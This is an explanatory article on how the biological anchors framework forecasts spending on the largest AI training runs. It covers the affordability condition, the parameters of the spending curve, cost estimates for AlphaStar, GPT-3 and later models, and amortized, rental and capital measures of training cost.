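# Projected willingness to spend on the largest AI training runs in the biological anchors framework

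## What the spending forecast does in the biological anchors framework

Biological anchors is a framework for forecasting when artificial intelligence could transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set it out in a draft report in 2020. Cotra estimated when some project could afford enough computation to build such AI, instead of estimating directly when it will arrive. That estimate depends partly on a forecast of willingness to spend, which is the most that any single project would pay for the computation of one training run in a given year.

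A training run is one continuous computation that produces an AI model. During the run, a great many chips repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the very large set of numbers it consists of, until it performs well on its training data. Researchers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

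Transformative AI (TAI) is AI whose effect on the economy would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview Daniel Filan published in 2021, Cotra quantified this as growth ten times faster than today's, so that the economy doubles in about two and a half years instead of about twenty-five. The definition doesn't specify what the software looks like, so the cost of TAI is hard to estimate. Cotra therefore forecasts something narrower, a "transformative model", which is a single trained model general enough that running many copies of it would bring about this change.

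Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, dated July 2020, has four parts, the last of which covers affordability. According to a notice at the front, it is work in progress and does not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. When Cotra invited comments that September, in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the specific estimates were "very much in flux". The report ran to more than 200 pages and was still a draft when Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published an illustrated summary in 2022. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, called it the forecast he found most informative, though he thought its many assumptions and uncertain estimates made it less reliable.

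The year in which a transformative model becomes affordable is only a proxy for the year in which transformative AI arrives. Cotra told Filan that developers might get there sooner with a collection of cheaper, specialized models. They might also get there later if they can pay for the chips but lack the data or training environments. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that Cotra's best-guess inputs give about a 46% chance that the computation is attainable by 2050. Cotra's own median date for transformative AI was 2050, and in August 2022 she moved it to 2040.

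### The affordability condition

Four quantities decide whether a project can afford the run in a given year Y:

- S(Y) is the number of dollars that one project would spend on the run's computation.
- P(Y) is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys.
- R is the number of FLOP that training a transformative model would take with the algorithms of 2020.
- A(Y) is the factor by which better algorithms have cut that requirement since then.

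The run is affordable when

S(Y) × P(Y) ≥ R / A(Y)

The left side is the computation the money buys, and the right side is the computation the run needs that year. Cotra estimates R from six comparisons with biology, the "anchors". They range from the computation one human brain performs by adulthood (a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP, after adjustments) to the computation of all nervous systems over evolutionary history (about 10⁴¹ FLOP). She weights the six and combines them into one probability distribution.

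Because R is a distribution, the condition gives a probability for each year and not a yes or no. The probability is the share of the distribution that lies at or below S × P × A. (Strictly, Cotra gives each anchor its own rate of algorithmic progress, so A varies somewhat from one to the next.)

Cotra expected the largest training run of 2025 to cost about $1 billion. In 2022 she revised her estimate of what a dollar would buy in 2025 to about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so $1 billion would buy about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. One of the middle anchors has a median requirement of about 10³² FLOP, some 26,000 times as much. Raising the budget from $1 billion to $100 billion would close a factor of 100 of that gap, and cheaper chips and better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of about 260.

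Because the terms multiply, a tenfold larger budget has the same effect as a tenfold fall in the price of computation. An error in the spending forecast can therefore be expressed as a delay. If chips and algorithms each double what a dollar can do every two and a half years, together they double it every fifteen months. If projects always spend a tenth of what Cotra expects, and spending has stopped rising quickly, these improvements make up the missing factor of ten in a little over four years.

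This is modest compared with the uncertainty about R. Cotra's estimate of R spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while her spending forecast rises by about five, from the few million dollars of the largest runs in 2020 to its eventual ceiling. When asked which parameters matter most, she named the computing power of the brain first and the "horizon length" second. The horizon length is roughly how long a model must act before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded.

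The result still changes a good deal if the growth rate of spending is wrong, and not just its level. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, the XPT, in which forecasters with strong track records answered questions close to some of Cotra's inputs. Their median answers implied that spending on the largest run would double only every 8.4 years, several times slower than Cotra assumed. When Hadshar put the forecasters' figures for spending, chip prices and algorithms into Cotra's model, the probability of transformative AI by 2050 fell from about 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved to around 2090. Of the inputs the tournament covered, the growth rate of spending made the largest difference.

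A forecast of this form can also get the spending right and still miss the date. Astral Codex Ten judges that Cotra came close on both spending and FLOP per dollar, but that her headline date in the 2050s is no longer plausible. The main error was in A, because Cotra assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year and Epoch AI's later data put the figure at about 200%. The same retrospective quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who complains that Cotra entered core variables such as the price of computation as single values instead of distributions, which made the model overconfident. The same complaint applies to spending, since Cotra's model uses one figure for each year and its output probabilities therefore don't reflect uncertainty about how much companies will pay.

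Cotra's distribution for the requirement, R, also includes a judgment about what people with money will try. She gave less weight to low values of R because, if a transformative model had cost only a million dollars at the time, somebody would very probably have trained one already, whereas she was indifferent at a cost of $30 billion.

### What the spending figure covers

S covers only the computation for the final training run. It excludes salaries, data and training environments, as well as the smaller experiments and failed attempts that come before the final run. Most of the large sums in news about AI measure something else. In a passage of the report that Hadshar quotes, Cotra guessed that the total cost of a large project could fall to between two and ten times the cost of computation for the final run. If a company spends $10 billion on developing a model, including $2 billion on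 computation for the final run, the figure to compare with Cotra's forecast is $2 billion. Even that figure depends on whether one counts the chips' rent, wear or purchase price. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* also covers only the computation for the final run, so its historical series is a natural comparison.

The figure is also the spending on the largest single project, not the industry total. If five companies each train a $400 million model in the same year, S for that year is $400 million. The arithmetic is the same whether the buyer is a company or a state. For the years up to 2040, Cotra considers the cash and borrowing power of large technology companies, and she uses government megaprojects only to set the upper limit.

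Amounts are in dollars of 2020, so anyone who compares them with a later bill has to take out inflation first.

Cotra's forecast includes unreleased models and dates a run by its completion, whether or not the developer publishes it. In 2020 she guessed that the largest proprietary run was already two to eight times the size of AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system and the most expensive published run at the time. Including unreleased models makes the forecast harder to check, since the public record gives only a lower bound on S. The XPT question also counted unreleased models, but Hadshar found no mention of them in the forecasters' reasoning and could not tell whether the forecasters disagreed with Cotra or had overlooked them.

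The forecast of willingness to spend is also conditional. For the years after 2025, Cotra asks what a company would pay if it had already worked its way up to billion-dollar runs and saw a transformative model as the possible prize. The later part of the curve does not describe a world where AI had disappointed its investors, in which the same company might pay far less.

### Why money has a forecast of its own

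Computation in the largest training runs has grown both because chips deliver more computation per dollar and because buyers spend more. A forecast that simply extends this growth, without treating spending separately, doesn't distinguish between the two causes. Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) points out that it was unclear how much of the past trend came from each, and that the answer matters for how long the trend can last.

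Spending on the largest training run can grow much faster than the price of computation falls. Price declines depend on engineering and manufacturing, and Cotra expected the price to halve about every two and a half years. A company with $100 billion in cash can multiply a budget of a few million dollars as soon as a handful of executives agree. Cotra projected that spending on the largest run would double about every six months from 2020 to 2025. Those ten doublings would multiply the computation a developer could buy for the largest run by about 1,000, while the two halvings in price over the same period would contribute a factor of 4.

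No buyer can keep doubling its spending at that pace for long. Another ten doublings would take the price of one run from $1 billion in 2025 to about $1 trillion in 2030, more than four times the $233 billion that Epoch AI gives as 1% of American GDP in 2021. Before Cotra, Ryan Carey had extended the spending trend of the time in a 2018 analysis, cited by Heim, and found that it would have to end within 3.5 to 10 years, even if someone was prepared to spend 1% of GDP on a megaproject. Physics and manufacturing limit chips too, but Cotra projects that the price of computation will keep improving for decades after spending growth slows, so a single trend line for computation would hide the slowdown in spending.

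After the break, spending on a run can grow only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year. At that rate it takes some 23 years to double, so nearly all further progress has to come from chips and algorithms. The spending forecast therefore matters most in the first decade or two, which were also the years Open Philanthropy cared about most. Cotra told Filan that the threshold for its decisions was a probability in the tens of percent that transformative AI would arrive within 10 to 20 years.

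Cotra's spending forecast has the same general shape as her forecasts for chips and algorithms, which rise at a steady exponential rate and then level off. A starting value, a growth rate and a ceiling determine the curve. The ceiling is a fixed share of the largest country's GDP, so it keeps rising slowly. Spending saturates when it nears the ceiling and its growth slows to that of GDP. Actual training runs now provide a check on the starting value and the first years of growth. Cotra based later growth on what technology companies could raise, and the ceiling on an analogy with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. The saturation date follows from the starting value, growth rate and ceiling, so it has no separate evidence.

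## The spending curve and its four numbers

Four numbers determine how much Cotra expects the largest training run to cost in any year from 2025 to 2100:

- The largest run of 2025 costs $1 billion.
- After that, spending doubles about every two years.
- Spending can't exceed 1% of the GDP of the largest country.
- That country's GDP grows by 3% a year.

The amounts are in 2020 dollars, so the 3% is growth on top of inflation. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* explains that Cotra starts the curve in 2025 because she expected the rapid scale-up of the preceding five years to slow down then.

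Readers who disagree with one of the numbers can enter their own in a template spreadsheet that Cotra published along with her Python model, according to *Draft report on AI timelines*. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* quotes her invitation to do so, in which she calls her forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms "much more tentative and unstable" than her estimates of the training requirement.

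### From four numbers to a curve

It helps to begin with two simpler curves. U(Y) is what the largest run would cost in year Y if spending kept doubling forever, with D as the doubling time in years. C(Y) is the ceiling in that year:

U(Y) = $1 billion × 2^((Y − 2025) / D)

C(Y) = $243 billion × 1.03^(Y − 2025)

The $243 billion comes from American GDP, which was about $21 trillion in 2020. One percent of that is $210 billion, and five years of growth at 3% bring it to $243 billion in 2025.

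The crudest way to combine the two curves is a sharp cap, which sets each year's spending to the smaller of U and C. With a doubling time of two years, U reaches C in 2042, at about $405 billion. Spending grows by 41% a year until then and by 3% a year afterward.

Cotra's curve bends instead of breaking. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes it as logistic, the S-shaped curve that biologists use for a population filling up its habitat. Hadshar describes the same behavior in terms of the doubling time, which lengthens as spending nears the ceiling. A simple formula that fits both descriptions is

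S(Y) = U(Y) × C(Y) / (U(Y) + C(Y))

While U is tiny compared with C, the formula gives almost exactly U. Once U is far larger than C, it gives almost exactly C. In between, S as a share of the ceiling follows a standard logistic curve. (Other formulas would fit the two descriptions as well. If the curve levels off in orders of magnitude and not in dollars, for instance, growth probably starts to slow earlier.)

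The two versions differ most in 2042, the year when U equals C. The smooth formula then gives half the ceiling, so the largest run costs about $200 billion on the smooth curve and $405 billion on the capped one. Spending also slows much more gradually on the smooth curve. With an initial two-year doubling time, it passes 10% of the ceiling in 2035 and reaches 90% in 2049. Its annual growth falls from 41% in 2025 to 28% in 2040 and about 6% in 2050.

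The smooth version is easier to believe. Under a sharp cap, a company would raise its budget by 41% in the year before a single run cost 1% of GDP, and then almost stop raising it. Lenders and shareholders would more likely have balked well before that. But the smooth version makes the forecast harder to interpret, because spending doesn't saturate in any single year. "Spending saturates in 2042" could mean that growth has stopped, or that it has fallen by about half.

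More recent forecasters have also preferred a gradual slowdown. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, computation grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. The yearly multiple then declines linearly from 2 in 2030 to 1.25 in 2058. METR's series measures computation, not dollars, and its slowdown is set by date. In a logistic curve, the slowdown depends on how close spending is to the ceiling, so a lower starting value delays it.

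### Two years or two and a half

The sources disagree on only one of the four numbers, the doubling time. In the text of her report, Cotra argues that a project would pay about $100 billion for a run in 2040. She compares this with $1 billion in 2025 and concludes that spending doubles in "about two years". Epoch AI also gives two years, in a summary that Cotra commented on in detail. But Hadshar lists 2.5 years among the inputs to Cotra's model, and notes that Cotra reviewed the comparison.

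That footnote doesn't record Cotra choosing a doubling time of 2.5 years over 2. The spreadsheet labels this input the doubling time "at start of period (2025)", and Hadshar wanted to compare it with a rate that the tournament's forecasts implied for 2024 to 2050. Cotra confirmed that it made sense to treat her number as the doubling time from 2025 onwards. Hadshar's own summary of Cotra's reasoning still gives a doubling time of two years for 2025 to 2040.

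Neither figure is exact. Growing from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years, which has been rounded generously down to 2 and up to 2.5.

Doublings take longer as spending nears the ceiling, so the early ones have to be shorter than the 2.3-year average. The slowdown therefore cannot explain a starting value of 2.5. On the smooth formula, spending reaches $100 billion in 2040 if the doubling time starts at about 2.1 years. If it starts at 2.5, the largest run of 2040 costs only $55 billion, little more than half of what Cotra argued for. Two years is the better reading of her argument, even if the probabilities Hadshar reports were calculated with 2.5.

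The table gives both versions of the curve for both doubling times, in billions of 2020 dollars.

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year doubling, sharp cap | 1 | 5.7 | 32 | 181 | 509 |
| Two-year doubling, smooth | 1 | 5.5 | 29 | 122 | 468 |
| 2.5-year doubling, sharp cap | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 509 |
| 2.5-year doubling, smooth | 1 | 3.9 | 15 | 55 | 340 |
| Ceiling (1% of GDP) | 243 | 282 | 327 | 379 | 509 |

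Lengthening the doubling time from two years to 2.5 makes little difference to spending for the first decade. With a sharp cap, the gap is widest in 2042, when spending with a two-year doubling time has just reached the ceiling and spending with a 2.5-year doubling time is at $122 billion, less than a third of the ceiling. The slower curve catches up when it reaches the ceiling in 2047.

The effect on the date of transformative AI is smaller still, because chips and algorithms keep improving whichever number is right. In 2040, spending on the faster capped curve is 2.8 times as high as on the slower one, a difference of 1.5 doublings. If chips and algorithms together double what a dollar can do every 15 months, a project on the slower curve gains 1.2 doublings of useful computation a year, including the growth in its spending, so it reaches the faster curve's 2040 level about 15 months late.

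Yearly growth rates can hide the difference between a two-year and a 2.5-year doubling time. Astral Codex Ten uses yearly multiples, so 1.4 means growth of 40% a year. A two-year doubling time corresponds to a multiple of 1.41 and a 2.5-year doubling time to 1.32, so slightly careless rounding can turn one into the other.

### Changing one number at a time

Some larger changes matter a great deal, each in a different decade. The next table starts from the two-year doubling time with a sharp cap, which makes it easy to see where each number takes effect. Each of the other rows changes one number. Amounts are again in billions of 2020 dollars.

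| | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 | Meets the ceiling in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 5.7 | 32 | 181 | 509 | 2042 |
| Ceiling of 10% of GDP | 1 | 5.7 | 32 | 181 | 5,088 | 2049 |
| Start at $100 million | 0.1 | 0.57 | 3.2 | 18 | 509 | 2049 |
| Doubling every year | 1 | 32 | 327 | 379 | 509 | 2033 |

Raising the ceiling from 1% of GDP to 10% makes no difference to spending until 2042, but multiplies it by ten by 2050. On the smooth curve, the effect begins a little sooner because the lower ceiling was already slowing growth. The largest run of 2040 costs $173 billion instead of $122 billion. Even so, the choice of ceiling mainly affects forecasts for the 2040s and later, and has almost no effect on a forecast for 2035.

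The starting value, by contrast, affects spending only before 2050. If the largest run of 2025 costs $100 million instead of $1 billion, spending is ten times lower in every year until 2042, and the gap then closes by 2050. Spending reaches any given level below the ceiling 6.6 years later. The delay in affordable computation is only about two and a half years, because chips and algorithms are improving while spending rises. After spending levels off, a tenfold shortfall would cause a delay of more than four years. Cotra's own conservative forecast for 2025, which Hadshar gives as $300 million, would set spending back by three and a half years.

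A one-year doubling time has its largest effect in the early 2030s. The largest run costs almost six times as much in 2030 as it otherwise would, and ten times as much in 2035. The difference falls to a factor of two by 2040, because the faster curve has been at the ceiling since 2033, and disappears by 2050.

Doubling every year is consistent with recent growth. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of computation for the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, doubling every nine and a half months. The 90% confidence interval runs from 2.0 to 2.9, so one doubling a year is at the slow end. If spending kept growing 2.4-fold a year from $1 billion in 2025, it would reach the ceiling in 2031. This doesn't refute Cotra, because the measured trend covers only the years before the slowdown she expected. But her curve depends on that slowdown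 happening, and a mistake about it would show in the 2030s.

GDP growth matters least. If the largest economy grows by 2% a year instead of 3%, spending reaches the ceiling about half a year earlier, and the ceiling in 2050 is $399 billion instead of $509 billion. The difference becomes large only toward 2100, when the ceiling under 2% growth is less than half of what it would be under 3%.

These results depend on the other numbers staying near Cotra's values. The tournament forecasters' medians are a starting value of $35 million and a doubling time of 8.4 years. If these replace Cotra's values while the ceiling and GDP growth stay the same, the largest run costs about $275 million in 2050 and $17 billion in 2100, when the ceiling is $2.2 trillion. Spending would not reach the ceiling until late in the 22nd century, so for someone who accepts those two medians, it doesn't matter whether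 the ceiling is 1% of GDP or 10%.

Cotra's use of single values also affects this curve. Suppose the doubling time could be anything from 1 to 2.5 years. With a sharp cap, spending in 2035 then lies between $16 billion and $327 billion, a twentyfold range, but spending in 2050 is $509 billion whatever the doubling time, because the ceiling is also a single number. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* argues that proper ranges for the inputs would make the forecast wider and, together with slower progress in chips, later. One reader replied that the forecast would widen in both directions, which should also raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030.

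## What the largest training runs of 2019 and 2020 cost

Cotra's spending forecast starts from AlphaStar, which DeepMind published in October 2019. She estimated that training it took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. Like most cost figures from those years, this is an outsider's estimate, and estimates for a single run can differ severalfold.

### From FLOP to dollars

Cotra priced computation by the V100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. Hadshar quotes her two main assumptions, a rental price of about $1 an hour and a utilization of about one third. Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves in practice, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. A V100 has a theoretical peak of 112 trillion FLOP per second, so the estimate for AlphaStar runs as follows:

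1. One third of 112 trillion is about 37 trillion FLOP per second.
2. Over the 3,600 seconds in an hour, that comes to 1.34 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.
3. Dividing 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP by this hourly output gives about 970,000 chip-hours.
4. At $1 an hour, the run costs about $970,000.

DeepMind trained AlphaStar on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself, rather than on V100s, so the result is closer to what an outsider would have paid for the same computation than to Google's own cost.

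The FLOP count is uncertain too. DeepMind trained twelve agents for 44 days, each on 32 TPUs. One reconstruction, which assumes 420 trillion FLOP per second per TPU and one-third utilization, gives 2 × 10²³ FLOP. But 420 trillion is the speed of a four-chip board. A commenter on the 2021 forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* noticed the mistake and lowered the total to 6 × 10²². At Cotra's price per FLOP, the two counts give costs of $1.5 million and $450,000, and her own figure lies between them.

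Other estimates of training compute have changed much more. Epoch AI's 2023 dataset listed 3.7 × 10²² FLOP for AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program. A newer Epoch AI list gives 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/300 as much.

Cotra also treated AlphaStar as the most expensive published run, but it probably was not. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, two months before the date on Cotra's report, and training it took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, cost $1.5 million to train, about three times its estimate for AlphaStar. Correcting this would hardly change the starting point, because *Fermi estimate of future training runs*, which draws on a supplement to Cotra's report, puts all three runs in the low millions of dollars.

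### GPT-3 and the $4.6 million figure

By Cotra's method, GPT-3 took about 2.3 million V100-hours to train and cost $2.3 million. The figure people usually quote, $4.6 million, comes from *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Li's technical overview on the website of Lambda, a company that rents out chips. Li assumed a speed of 28 trillion FLOP per second, at which a single V100 would need 355 years, and used Lambda's price of $1.50 an hour.

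Li estimated the speed instead of measuring it. The V100 can do 14 trillion FLOP per second at ordinary precision, and Li doubled this to allow for less precise arithmetic. The chip can reach a peak of 112 trillion using special circuits for multiplying matrices, but Li expected training to gain much less from them than the specifications suggest. Li acknowledges in a footnote that some language models run up to four times as fast as at ordinary precision. With that speedup, the same calculation gives a cost of $2.3 million.

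AIwire (2020) quoted a separate estimate that June, of 155 V100-years and nearly $4 million. It assumes record speeds and no time lost to communication between chips. This works out to about $3 per chip-hour, twice Li's price. The estimate also assumes chips run more than twice as fast as Li did, so the two totals nearly agree by coincidence.

In 2023 Epoch AI estimated the cost of owning the chips instead of renting them. It spread the purchase price over two years of use and assumed 35% utilization. This puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $700,000 based on the average price trend for graphics chips, or $1.1 million based on the price of the V100.

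The table compares the four V100-based estimates for GPT-3. The last two hourly prices, and AIwire's speed, are back-calculated from the published totals.

| | Speed achieved (trillion FLOP per second) | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's method | 37 | $1.00 | $2.3 million |
| Li | 28 | $1.50 | $4.6 million |
| AIwire | 64 | about $3 | nearly $4 million |
| Epoch AI, V100 price | 39 | about $0.50 | $1.1 million |

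The hourly price varies sixfold and the speed only a little more than twofold, so most of the disagreement is about price. A rental price has to cover servers, networking, electricity, the building and the provider's profit, while Epoch AI counted only the chip. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* multiplies the price of a V100 by 1.69 for its share of the server and by a further 1.23 for the network between servers, which together roughly double it. Electricity adds less, about $170,000 for GPT-3 by Epoch AI's estimate.

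Adding these items to Epoch AI's $1.1 million gives about $2.5 million, close to the result from Cotra's method. But Cotra wrote in 2022 that big companies pay a third to a half of the rental price she had used, which would lower her method's estimate for GPT-3 to between $800,000 and $1.2 million. A cost of $1 million to $2.5 million for the final run fits this evidence best, and $4.6 million looks too high.

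A later figure seems to support the higher number. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* puts the cost of GPT-3's hardware at $4 million, but this covers the model's whole development, not just the final run. The paper estimates that development takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computation as the final run, so the final run's share is between $1 million and $3.3 million. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) also warns that developers train each model many times, to find good settings and to average out random variation, so the total can be several times the cost of a single run.

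OpenAI trained the full-size GPT-3 only once, however. According to the speaker AIwire quotes, OpenAI found a bug in its data cleaning after training and couldn't afford to train the model again. This is direct evidence that the company with the largest published language model of 2020 was unwilling to spend another few million dollars to repair it. OpenAI might still have spent more than that on a better model, since repairing GPT-3 would have added little to its value.

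### The allowance for unreleased runs

Cotra allowed that the largest unreleased runs might have cost two to eight times as much as AlphaStar, or $2 million to $8 million. Her examples were the language models that might power Google Assistant or Google Translate.

GPT-3 is some evidence for the low end of this range. It took 2.4 times Cotra's figure for AlphaStar, and OpenAI finished training it before the public knew it existed. An $8 million run would have been more than three times the size of GPT-3, and no such run from that period is publicly known. The allowance was a reasonable guess, but the public record can't confirm its upper half.

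### The guesses for 2020 and 2021

Cotra also made two short-term predictions, which Hadshar quotes. She thought it "quite likely" that somebody would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021.

No known run had reached $20 million by the end of 2020 or $80 million by the end of 2021. The leading candidate in 2020 was GPT-3, which falls far short even if it cost $4.6 million. At the end of 2021, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's data was Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model from Microsoft and Nvidia, at $2.1 million to $3.0 million. Doubling the higher figure to include servers and networking, and doubling it again to convert an owner's cost into a rental price, gives $12 million, still less than a sixth of $80 million.

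Dollar estimates vary so much that it helps to check the predictions in FLOP too. At Cotra's 2020 price, $20 million buys 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and $80 million buys 1.1 × 10²⁵.

Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, close to the first amount. When Google published it in April 2022, Heim called it the most compute-intensive model known. Google had used 6,144 TPUs for 1,200 hours and 3,072 for another 336 hours, a total of 8.4 million chip-hours. At about $2.40 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $20 million. Epoch AI's estimate, again for chips alone and at 2022 prices, is $3.2 million.

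According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* estimates that training it cost $40 million for an owner of the hardware, and finds that estimates based on rental prices are about twice as high on average. Cotra uses rental prices, which would put the cost of GPT-4 at roughly $80 million.

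Runs of about the size Cotra expected were published, each about 15 months after her deadline. The actual delay was shorter, because she was predicting when a run would finish, and developers publish after that. PaLM cost less than she expected for a run of its size, so her first prediction was less accurate in dollars than in FLOP.

An unreleased run could still have met the predictions on time, though this is unlikely for the first. A developer would have had to train a model more than eight times the size of GPT-3 by the end of 2020 and keep it secret even when Google presented the smaller PaLM more than a year later.

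There were already signs that spending had slowed when Cotra wrote. In the 2021 forum post, alexlyzhov argued that the rapid growth in the largest runs had stopped around May 2018, just as OpenAI published a well-known analysis of that growth. Epoch AI's cost data show a similar lull, with no run costing more than AlphaGo Zero's $1.5 million for about four years.

But the lull was also a poor guide to later costs. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, one team cited GPT-3's $4.6 million cost as evidence that costs had flattened out. The tournament's median forecast for the end of 2024 was $35 million, which GPT-4's cost exceeded in early 2023.

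### How the guesses fit the forecast for 2025

Cotra's short-term predictions don't fit the growth rate she gave for 2020 to 2025. If spending starts at AlphaStar's $1 million at the beginning of 2020 and doubles every six months, it reaches $16 million at the end of 2021 and $1 billion at the beginning of 2025. The $16 million is a fifth of the $80 million she thought quite likely by the end of 2021.

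Going from $80 million to $1 billion takes 3.6 doublings. Spending would have to double every 10 months to reach $1 billion by the start of 2025, or every 11 to 12 months to reach it by the middle of that year. If spending had kept doubling every six months, the first billion-dollar run would have come in late 2023, and the largest run at the end of 2024 would have cost about $5 billion. Cotra predicted runs of *at least* $80 million, which makes the mismatch larger.

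Part of the mismatch comes from the starting point. The six-month doubling time fits if spending starts at AlphaStar's published cost, but Cotra thought unreleased runs already cost $2 million to $8 million. Starting from that range in mid-2020, spending would have to double every six to eight months to reach $1 billion at the beginning of 2025. At that rate, it would still be below $80 million at the end of 2021. Cotra may have expected growth to slow before 2025, or she may have made the two forecasts separately.

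Steady growth to $1 billion in 2025 required spending only $16 million on the largest run by the end of 2021, so missing the $80 million prediction is weaker evidence against a billion-dollar run in 2025 than it first appears. But spending was behind even that pace. If the largest run of 2021 cost between $3 million and $12 million, spending had to double every four to six months to reach $1 billion by the start of 2025.

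## Three ways to count the cost of a training run

Whether later runs made up the lost ground depends partly on how one counts their cost. GPT-4's final run cost about $40 million if one counts the value that its chips lost during the run, and about $800 million if one counts what the chips cost to buy. Both figures come from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, in which Ben Cottier and colleagues set out three measures:

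- Amortized cost is the part of the hardware's purchase price that the run uses up.
- Cloud rental cost is what the same chip-hours would cost on the rental market.
- Capital outlay is the full up-front price of the chips, servers and network on which the run takes place.

### Amortized cost

A company that owns its chips still has them when a run ends, but they are worth less because better chips have come out. Cottier and colleagues count that loss as part of the run's cost. They start from the price of a chip plus its share of the server and network equipment. An A100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2020, sold for $15,000 that year, and the extra equipment brings the total to about $31,000.

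They then assume that hardware loses 0.14 orders of magnitude of its value a year, because that is how fast the computing speed a dollar buys had been rising. A chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two:

value at start = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × age in years)

The run's share of the remaining value depends on the chip-hours it takes:

amortized cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

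There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32, so under the formula a run costs 32% of the chips' starting value per year of use. The true loss over a full year is only 28%, because each month's loss is taken from a smaller value. For runs of a few months, the difference is small. The approximation is convenient because it needs only chip-hours, which outsiders can often estimate even when they don't know how many chips the developer used or for how long.

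Electricity comes on top:

energy cost = price per kilowatt-hour × rated power × share of rated power drawn × overhead × chip-hours

The paper assumes that Nvidia hardware draws 75% of its rated power on average, and that cooling and power distribution add another 10% in the data centers of the largest technology companies. On average, chips make up 44% of the total cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network 17% and electricity 9%.

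Raising the assumed rate at which chips lose value from 0.14 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year increases the paper's estimates by only 30% on average, because chips that lose value faster are also worth less by the time the run starts. This offset doesn't apply to brand-new chips, for which the same change would double the cost.

Rental prices since 2024 suggest that some chips have held their value better than the formula assumes. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the posted prices of 75 providers. The median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. At the assumed decline of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, it would have fallen to about $0.70. The median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06, which is closer to the assumption. The mix of listings changes from month to month, and there was also a shortage. SemiAnalysis'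 *The Great GPU Shortage* describes high rental prices and almost no availability in early 2026. An owner whose chips hold their value gives up less by training on them, so the formula probably overstates amortized cost for those two years. It could understate the cost if the shortage ends suddenly.

The paper considers its amortized estimates for models trained on Nvidia chips accurate to within a factor of three or four, which gives a range of about $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. Costs are harder to estimate for Google's models because Google doesn't sell its TPUs, so they have no market price. The paper estimates that a TPU v4 cost about $2,200 to manufacture and that a comparable chip would have sold for about $12,100. It uses the geometric mean of the two, about $5,200.

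### Cloud rental cost

The rental formula has only two terms:

rental cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

The difficulty is choosing the price. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour for the same Nvidia chip. Cottier and colleagues use the price at the cloud company the developer most likely used, at about the time it would have obtained the chips. They use the rate for a three-year commitment, even for shorter rentals, because the quotes they requested showed that large customers can negotiate well below the list price.

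Rental estimates are on average twice as high as amortized estimates, and the provider's profit explains only part of the gap. Fortune (2026) puts the margin of the largest cloud companies at 30% or more. If 30% of the rent is profit, rent is 1.4 times the provider's cost. Rent also has to cover maintenance, interest and idle hours.

The paper could check its estimates against developers' own figures for only two models. BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, came from a project with a budget of about €3 million. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests a cost of about $1.2 million. The paper's estimates are $0.8–0.9 million amortized and $2 million rented. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3, the training log gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $2 million. The paper's estimates for that run are $0.7 million amortized and $1.5 million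 rented.

The amortized estimate was too low for both runs, slightly for BLOOM and by almost a factor of three for OPT. Two small runs aren't enough to show which method is better, and Meta's hourly rate was approximate. But these results give some reason to treat amortized estimates as a lower bound on what a run costs its developer.

### Capital outlay

Outlay is the purchase price per chip, again including servers and network, multiplied by the number of chips. It doesn't depend on how long the run lasts.

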